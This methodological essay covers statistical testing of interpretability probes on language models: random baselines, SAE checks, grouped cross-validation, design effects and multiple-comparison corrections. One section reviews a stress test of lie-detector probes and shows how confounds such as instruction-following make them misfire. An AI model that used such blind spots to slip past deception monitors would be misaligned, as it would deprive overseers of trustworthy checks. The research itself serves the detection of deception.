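The third experiment repeated a well-known test for "world models", in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations for its name. Here the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping its trained embeddings and randomising only the blocks. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and always predicting the average location gives 0.

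R² was already about 0.45 on the embeddings. It fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks, so random processing made the geography somewhat harder to read. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. This is good evidence that the trained blocks do something useful with geography, but not that they create most of it, since much of it is already in the embeddings. The standard deviation here is the spread among the random networks, so if they barely differ, even a modest gap in R² will span many standard deviations.

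### Why a nonsignificant result does not show that information is missing

Probes can read sentiment from every layer of BERT, so the first experiment does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The test looked only for an advantage of the trained network over the random ones, and it did not find one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about part-of-speech information, much of which is available from the tokens and survives the random layers.

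The increment may also be real but too small to detect. Suppose the random networks average 70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With 100 random networks, the p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four match or beat the trained network, so the trained network must score about 73.5%. A score of 72% would not be significant, even if the two extra points came entirely from training.

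The test can be more informative if the data set is chosen so that word counts don't predict the label. Word counts predict the sentiment of a film review well, which leaves a trained network little room to improve on them. But "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have identical word counts, so the counts can't show which animal is doing the chasing. If every sentence in the data set has a reversed partner like this, a classifier that uses only word counts performs at chance.

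### Baselines from outside the network

A random network indirectly measures how much of the structure is already in the text. Training the best possible classifier on the text itself is more direct.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) requires this of probes that try to detect benchmark contamination, meaning that a model saw a test's questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate suspect texts from texts the model has supposedly never seen, so it can succeed by using any difference between the two sets. Braun discusses a probe by Liu and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.698 on Wikipedia texts. The texts seen in training were older than the unseen ones, so their topics and style differed too. Das and colleagues found that classifiers with no access to the model can also score highly on data of this kind. When Liu and colleagues tested their probe on models that other researchers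 had deliberately contaminated, with seen and unseen questions from the same data set, its AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519.

Correcting for surface differences adds its own error. Braun estimated how much they contributed at each layer and subtracted it, but the estimate varied between splits of the data, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. If this variation is independent of the variation in the null distribution and the ratio is 1.4, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.4²), or about 1.7 times the original. A result that seemed to be 2.4 standard deviations above the null is then only 1.4 above it. The paper's one significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included this extra variation.

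A baseline can also be too easy to beat because it uses less of the text than the probe does. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that probes on the last token of each input to Llama-3-8B were well above 50% accurate in the later layers but close to 50% on the embeddings. The researchers had expected the low accuracy on the embeddings, since the embedding contains only that one token. By the later layers, the same position can contain information from everything before it. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the network moved information to the last position, but a classifier using word counts from the whole input might have been just as accurate as the probe.

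Another option is to probe a different model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. A linear probe on its activations, recorded just before it began to respond, predicted whether it would ask one with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at the best layer. None of 200 label shuffles matched that accuracy.

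Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. This probe's balanced accuracy was 0.72, which is 22 points above the chance level of 0.50. The probe on the larger model was 37 points above chance, so more than half of that margin was available without access to the model that made the decision. This is probably because some requests are more ambiguous than others, and a probe can detect that in any competent language model.

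The remaining 14 or 15 points may reflect the larger model's own decision, or the larger model may represent the request in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. A model of similar size that responds differently to the same requests would be a better control. With only 100 requests, both accuracies are also uncertain by several points.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If random networks preserve information about tokens, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find interpretable features in them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three randomised versions: one with all weights redrawn, one with all weights except the trained embeddings redrawn, and one from before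 the first training step. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so a repeated token had a different embedding each time.

They scored 100 features per SAE automatically. For each feature, a language model read examples of text that activated it and wrote an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the AUROC of these judgements.

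For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more clearly for the smallest models, which fits earlier work that had separated the two in one-layer networks.

An SAE feature's interpretability score can be accurate without showing what the network learned. An SAE on a random network can devote a feature to the word "bank", for example, and the explanation "the word 'bank'" will predict when that feature is active. Heap and colleagues found a sign of the difference between trained and random networks by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests increasingly general features.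 In the randomised models it stayed low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may learn something extra from trained networks, but argue that the average interpretability score does not show it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that in GPT-2, too, features from a random copy could get high explanation scores. But reproducibility did distinguish the trained model from the random copy. They trained many SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In one layer of the trained GPT-2, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, whereas features from the random copy were not reproducible across seeds.

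Even within the trained network, the features that rarely reappeared tended to be superficial. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. Removing stable features also harmed the network's predictions much more than removing the features that rarely reappeared. Reproducibility therefore usefully supplements explanation scores, although a feature can be reproducible without matching the human concept in its label.

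Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the design. They used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

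The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. For one type of SAE, the mean interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they stress that they are criticizing the measures, not SAEs in general.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, however, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. The activations come from Gemma-2-2B and have 2,304 dimensions. In that many dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in absolute value. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction it needs to learn, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

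The fully frozen baselines are stricter, and they did worse than ordinary SAEs on some measures. An ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for one with a frozen decoder and 60% for one with a frozen encoder. Researchers also tested whether they could edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and those with frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62. But when classifying texts with a single feature, SAEs with frozen decoders matched fully trained ones at 0.70. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so some were likely to correlate with almost any label.

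Good reconstruction is also weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 3,200 known features. One popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while another type recovered 99.9%. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that noise with the same mean and covariance as a small network's activations gave an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98.

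### SAE probes against strong baselines

An SAE's features contain no information that the activations lack, but they could still help a probe by making the relevant information easier to find, especially when there are few training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B.

Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They compared two imagined practitioners, one who could use only the baselines and one who could also use SAE probes. Each practitioner picks the best available method for each task on validation data and then scores it once on the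 test data. This avoids the misleading practice of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever scored best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance if that option sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Because noisy labels make the validation data unreliable, the researchers tested that case by comparing an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse.

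This is strong evidence against routinely using these SAEs to improve probes. It is weaker evidence about whether their features are real, because a feature can correspond to something in the network without helping a classifier that already has the full activations. The tasks also don't test how well SAEs suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label.

### Is a random network too weak or too strong a null model?

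The structure can come from either training or the input. A random network is a weak null model for properties that depend on context, because it has never learned which words in a sentence affect one another. Almost any trained language model should beat it. Beating it shows that training helped, but not that the network learned the particular concept in the probe's label. Jalal-Kamali's small model was a harder test because it was already good at reading requests.

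For properties that depend mostly on individual words, a random network can be a very strong null model. Training can make a network discard details that do not help with its task, and a random network has not been through that process. A trained network may therefore score lower than a random one on some property even though only the trained network uses it.

When Heap and colleagues redrew the weights, they matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the networks from before training did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore partly reflect differences in the scale of the weights.

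It helps to use a random network and a surface baseline together. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six networks trained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, with randomly initialised copies and with a simple classifier that used only the signal's power in five frequency bands. On sleep and emotion tasks, the random copy matched or beat the trained version for half of the networks. None of the six trained networks beat the frequency-band classifier at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

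One of the networks was the researchers' own. On a task involving imagined movements, its output layer had an AUROC of 0.507, barely above chance, compared with 0.741 for the frequency bands. A probe on an early layer reached 0.708, but the random twin had the same early peak, so the signal did not depend on training. The trained network's later layers had lost that signal.

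## How many independent observations does a set of activations contain?

The tests described so far treat every labelled example as an independent observation. But activations often come in related groups, and 10,000 related activations may provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations indicate that its final answer will be correct. The model answers 50 questions, using about 200 tokens each time, and the researcher records the activation at every token. This gives about 10,000 activations but only 50 right-or-wrong answers. The data are nested, since tokens belong to responses, responses to prompts, prompts to templates (fixed wordings with slots for names or numbers), and templates to data sets. At every level, members of the same group tend to resemble one another.

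Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In probing studies, it can make the accuracy wrong, or make the error bars around a correct accuracy far too narrow.

### How random splitting leaks labels

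One researcher tested how well a classifier could identify the response an activation came from. A small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which gave more than 10,000 activations at layer 10. The researcher randomly split the tokens into five folds and trained a logistic regression to predict which response each token came from. It was over 90% accurate on held-out tokens, compared with about 2% for guessing.

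Assigning tokens to folds at random would invalidate the test of a probe for "the final answer is correct". About 160 of a response's 200 tokens would be in the training data and 40 in the test data, all with the same label, so a probe could score well by identifying which response a token came from and reusing that response's label. With only 50 responses, a linear probe could probably do this even if each response's label were chosen at random. Its high held-out accuracy would be no evidence about a 51st question. A permutation test catches the problem only if it shuffles labels between whole responses, because shuffling them token by token also removes the shared labels that the probe exploits.

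*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects this flaw in an earlier version of the paper, which had reported that a linear probe identified the reply a person preferred with 84.5% accuracy. Each pair of replies had supplied two examples with opposite labels, the difference between their activations and the negative of that difference. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe had no constant term, so if it classified one correctly, it had to classify the other correctly too. When the data were split by pair, its accuracy was 61.5%.

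Leakage can also push a score below chance. A second probe in the earlier version judged replies one at a time and was only 21.75% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label, so the probe relied on features of the conversation and predicted the wrong label. The earlier version presented the low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. After the correction, the probe was 54.9% accurate. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same effect in another paired data set, where accuracy at one layer was 24.4% when the split separated the members of a pair and 56% when it kept them together.

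### Grouped cross-validation

The remedy is to keep related examples on the same side of every split:

1. Give each activation an identifier for its group, such as the question it came from.
2. Assign whole groups to folds, instead of single activations.
3. Use the same grouping for any inner split that chooses the probe's settings.
4. Count the groups that appear on both sides of a split. As Kirin stresses, the count must be zero.

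The right group depends on what the probe is supposed to generalise to. If the model answered each question four times, grouping by response could still put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, so the probe could use features specific to that question. A claim about new questions requires grouping by question, and a claim about new wordings requires grouping by template.

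Some groups are not obvious from the design of the data set. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe had an AUROC near 1.0 in a control that was supposed to be uninformative. The cause was identical or nearly identical activations in different folds, and putting all copies in the same fold removed the leak.

Grouping related examples does not always lower the score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect an error planted in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Correct and corrupted versions of the same problem could fall in different folds, so they repeated the analysis with whole problems held out, and the probes still detected the errors.

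Grouping also doesn't stop a probe from using question difficulty. A probe can predict wrong answers to new questions by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across questions in a logic task, its AUROC was 0.758, but on a second set of questions, simple features of the question and the model's confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Within a question, where difficulty is constant, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. If those pairs are independent, the 95% interval is about 64% to 84%, so the probe detects something besides difficulty.

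### The design effect

Even without leakage, the 10,000 tokens are not 10,000 independent tests of the probe. Suppose there are k responses with m tokens each, and each token has a score, such as 1 if the probe classifies it correctly and 0 if not. Let σ² be the variance of a score, and let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same response. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) defines the intraclass correlation as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if tokens from the same response are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all tokens within each response have the same score.

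The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A response has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of its total score is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Different responses are independent, so the variance of the total over all k responses is k times this. Dividing by (km)² gives the variance of the average score:

(σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

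The first factor is what km independent tokens would give. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, traces it to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 50 responses of 200 tokens and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, and the effective sample size is 10,000/100.5, or about 100. The true standard error is about ten times what the usual formula gives. Longer responses would hardly help. Doubling their length to 400 tokens would give 20,000 activations, but the effective sample size would still be about 100 because it can't exceed k/ρ. Doubling the number of responses would double the effective sample size.

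The ρ in this formula describes the scores, not the activations, so researchers have to estimate it from the scores they are averaging. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

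### Honest error bars

The simplest way to get correct error bars is to average within each group, here a response, and apply ordinary methods to the 50 averages. Aarts and colleagues accept this when each group belongs to a single condition, but they prefer a multilevel model, which uses more of the data by estimating the variation within and between groups separately. Averaging loses little if the groups are all about the same size.

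A clustered standard error keeps the individual scores. For each group, the researcher adds up the scores' deviations from the overall average, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of observations n:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups (sum of deviations in the group)²]

Suppose a probe is right on 10, 10, 6 and 4 tokens in four responses of ten tokens each. Its accuracy is 75%, so the expected number per response is 7.5, and the deviations are 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −3.5. Their squares add up to 27, so the standard error clustered by response is (√27)/40, or about 0.13. The usual formula for 40 independent tokens gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or about 0.07.

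The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Four responses are far too few to rely on the formula, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a 5% threshold produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that clustered intervals fail on small test sets, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

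AUROC is not an average of separate scores, so the formula above does not apply to it directly. The cluster bootstrap does:

1. Draw 50 responses at random from the 50 held-out ones, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every token of each drawn response, as many times as the response was drawn.
3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

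*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated blood tests, with six measurements from each of 100 pigs. In one simulation, all of a pig's measurements had the same label, just as all tokens in a response share the label "correct" or "incorrect". With ρ near 0.45, 95% intervals from an ordinary bootstrap, which draws single measurements, contained the true AUROC only about 75% of the time. With ρ near 0.98, this fell to about 55%. The cluster bootstrap's intervals contained it about 94% of the time in both cases. When ρ was 0.02, the two methods performed almost equally well.

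Sometimes the groups are so small that the choice between a clustered and an ordinary bootstrap hardly matters. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 people's biographies, and the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

When every group contains both of the conditions being compared, grouping can make the comparison more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out when the researchers compared models, and multiplying the variance by the design effect would have been a mistake. A researcher can instead compute the difference within each prompt and treat those differences as the data. Ignoring the prompts is still wrong, because the difference may be larger for some than for others. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, ignoring that kind of variation raised the false positive rate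 from 5% to as much as 20% to 50%.

### Training runs as observations

All of these methods can give a precise answer about one network. But for a claim about what BERT models in general represent, a single BERT model is one observation, however many sentences it processes. Another training run, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, might give a different result.

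Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. In one experiment, they trained small classifiers on each frozen model's activations to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between the classifier's bias for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across training runs, so a researcher with only one of the models could have reported either almost no bias or a lot of it.

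The *Multi-Bootstrap* accounts for uncertainty from both the training runs and the test examples. In each round, it draws 25 training runs with replacement and, separately, draws test examples with replacement (here, the 60 occupations). It then averages the results of the drawn runs on the drawn examples. To compare models before and after a change, it uses the same draws for both.

Sellam and colleagues used it to test whether training on text with swapped pronouns reduces the bias. Giving each of the 25 models some extra training on such text lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with p = 0.001. They also trained 25 new models on such text from the start, and the average was lower still, by 0.064. Whether that further reduction was significant depended on what they resampled:

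| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The first p-value supports a claim about new training runs tested on the same 60 occupations. Extending that claim to other occupations requires the last p-value, which is not significant.

Few researchers can train a large language model 25 times. With only one training run, they can still make well-supported claims about that model, but testing it on more prompts will not support claims about how such models usually turn out.

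### Data sets as observations

A claim that a probe detects lying or truth is about a concept that occurs in many kinds of text. A data set usually contains only one kind of text, and its true and false examples may differ in ways other than truth that the probe can use.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier work, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe. They had three language models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The 15 roles and about 1,500 questions gave 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant.

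In the first test, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that the model was playing a role. In the second test, the researchers put the true and false answers after the same role-playing instructions, which removed that clue.

In three further tests, the false answer had a property that true answers often have. In the first, earlier examples in the conversation made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the model played a character who privately believed the false answer. In the third, only the false answer followed the formatting instructions. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

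These are the AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Own instructions | Same role | Likelihood | Character's belief | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
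| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four probes have similar AUROCs in the first test, from 0.90 to 0.94, but in the other tests they range from near 0 to 1. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the false answer above the true one, probably because it was detecting obedience to instructions.

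Sampling error cannot explain differences this large. The formatting test had 200 true and 200 false answers, so if they were independent, a 95% interval around an AUROC would extend at most about 0.06 in either direction. But that interval only describes how the probe would do on more questions of the same kind, and switching to a different kind moved the first probe's AUROC from 0.993 to 0.141.

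The researchers designed these tests to expose weaknesses, so the average of a row does not estimate how well a probe works in ordinary use. The new probe's perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because its training data included questions where the model was told to give the false answer, which taught the probe to separate truth from obedience and likelihood. Its score of 0.976 in the same-role test is better evidence, but that score is also an average. On another model, Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 in that test but only 0.693 when the role was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

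A probe can pass several tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the likelihood, belief and formatting tests, but 0.171 on the same-role test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other unidentified confounding factors.

One response is to train on more kinds of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one kind of lying, in which the model was expected to lie, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, while a probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one. This shows that one direction can work for all of them, but not that it would work for a kind of lie missing from the training data.

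To test that, researchers can apply grouped cross-validation to whole data sets, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. Goel and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with five types of arithmetic error. The number of observations is then the number of data sets or types, which is usually small. Groups within each data set still matter. Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) based its conclusions on data sets unlike those used for training, but one of its two tests for deception had 54 examples from only 27 scenarios.

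## How many layers, features and settings were tried?

The language model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose a researcher tests all 1,024 heads for a link with sentiment at a threshold of 0.05, and no head has such a link. The expected number of false positives is 1,024 × 0.05, or about 51. If the researcher then describes only the ten heads with the smallest p-values, readers won't know that the other 1,014 were tested.

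The expected number of false positives is 51 even if the tests are correlated, but correlation makes the actual number vary more from study to study. False positives then tend to cluster, as in the salmon's brain scan, so six significant layers in a row don't count as six separate replications.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.05/m chance of producing a false positive. These chances add up to at most 0.05, so the probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is also at most 0.05, however the tests are correlated. With one test for each of 1,024 heads, the corrected threshold is about 0.00005.

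A p-value from B shuffles cannot be below 1/(B + 1), so reaching a threshold of 0.05/1,024 takes at least 20,479 shuffles. With fewer, no head can pass, however strong its link with sentiment. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran eight ablation tests with 500 random baselines each. Its smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002, well below the corrected threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Jalal-Kamali used 200 shuffles at each layer, and the real probe beat all of them from layer 16 onward. But the resulting p-value of 1/201 is too large to survive a Bonferroni correction for more than ten tests.

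*Holm's procedure* sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If k of the null hypotheses are true, at least k tests remain when the procedure reaches the first of them, so the threshold there is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those k p-values to be at or below 0.05/k, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's procedure rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, without extra assumptions.

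The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target FDR, and declares the k smallest p-values significant. Here are all three procedures on five made-up p-values, with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
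|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The third p-value misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but it is still significant under that method because the fourth p-value meets its threshold.

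Holm's correction suits a handful of claims that must each be reliable on its own, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of candidates for further study, where a few false positives do little harm. For example, Jeon and colleagues tested 30 pairs of network and data set to see whether pretraining helped after they had trained the whole network on a task. The 95% interval excluded zero for nine pairs, and five of these remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

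An FDR of 5% is an average over repeated studies, so the share of false positives in any one list can be higher. It also applies only to the complete list, so a researcher who picks the five most surprising features from a list of 100 may have picked mostly false ones. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m removes that requirement, but the divisor is about 7.5 for 1,024 tests.

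Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models carry more information about the letters in a word when a prompt asks for it. They applied Holm's procedure to the four tasks that this claim covers, and all four results remained significant. They ran 21 tests on a separate question, about the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. Trends with uncorrected p-values of 0.005 and 0.010 were not significant after correction.

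Correcting for multiple tests is more lenient when the tests are split into smaller families. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared pairs of layers by how well they predict activity in 416 brain regions, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to each pair separately. A 12-layer network has 66 pairs of layers. If the layers in every pair predicted every region equally well, each pair would still have up to a 5% chance of a false positive in at least one region, so about three pairs might show one. Correcting each pair separately is acceptable for a claim about one pair chosen in advance, but not for a claim about a pair chosen because its results looked the most interesting.

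Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix p-values that were calculated incorrectly. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports how probe performance changes with depth for five parts of a citation. The p-value for the venue, 0.037, is not significant after a Bonferroni correction but is after a Holm correction, because the other four are much smaller. Pseudoreplication is a more serious problem. The tests treat 32 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so all five p-values are probably too small.

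### The maximum-statistic test

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible correlation between tests, so they can be needlessly strict when layers are similar. If all 32 layers had identical scores, there would really be only one test, but Bonferroni would still demand a p-value of 0.0016. A permutation test can measure the correlation instead:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and retrain the probe at every layer on the same shuffled labels.
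2. Record only the highest score of any layer.
3. Repeat B times.
4. Compare the real scores with these B maxima, using the usual permutation formula.

Each shuffle repeats the researcher's search for the best layer, so the maximum scores from the shuffles show how high the best score can get by chance. A layer is significant after correction if its real score is higher than 95% of these maxima. Two hundred shuffles can give a corrected p-value of 0.005, however many layers there are. If some layers' scores are noisier than others, the noisiest layers will produce most of the maxima. To prevent this, the researcher should first subtract the chance level from each layer's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of that layer's scores over the shuffles.

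When many layers or heads are tried, the best score can be well above chance by luck alone. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative test examples has mean 0.5 and variance (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀). *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses this variance formula to plan audits. With 50 examples of each kind, the standard deviation is about 0.058, and one useless layer would exceed 0.60 about 5% of the time. The best score among 32 independent useless layers would average 0.62 and would exceed 0.67 about 5% of the time. Among 1,024 independent useless heads, the best score would average about 0.69.

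Real layers are correlated, so the correct threshold for 32 of them lies somewhere between 0.60 and 0.67, and the shuffles show where.

### Choosing a layer and scoring it on the same data

Choosing the layer with the best score inflates that score, even if the layer is truly better than chance. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best measured score will be about 0.80 on average, but on new data the same layer will average 0.70. The same inflation occurs when a researcher tries many directions or SAE features and reports the one with the largest effect.

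Jeon and colleagues measured how much the reported peak score for EEG networks changes when the stage is chosen on validation data instead of test data. They trained a probe at every stage of six networks and their random copies on each of three data sets, for 36 cases in all. In each case, they compared the highest score on the test data, which many studies report, with the test score of the stage that scored highest on separate validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191.

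Choosing the layer on validation data also changed what the results seemed to show about middle layers. When researchers choose the best layer on test data, its score can't be lower than the output layer's, because the output layer is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues used validation data instead, an apparent advantage over the output layer turned into a deficit of more than 0.01 in 9 of the 36 cases. For one network, the difference went from +0.006 to −0.139. In 11 cases the advantage was genuine.

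Most of the drop came from one small data set, whose test set had 159 recordings from only four people. The average drop there was about 0.075, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two data sets, which had 1,152 and 2,600 test recordings. Not all of the drop is inflation, because choosing a layer on a small validation set can mean choosing one that really is worse, which also widens the gap between the two scores. The best layer's true score probably lies between them.

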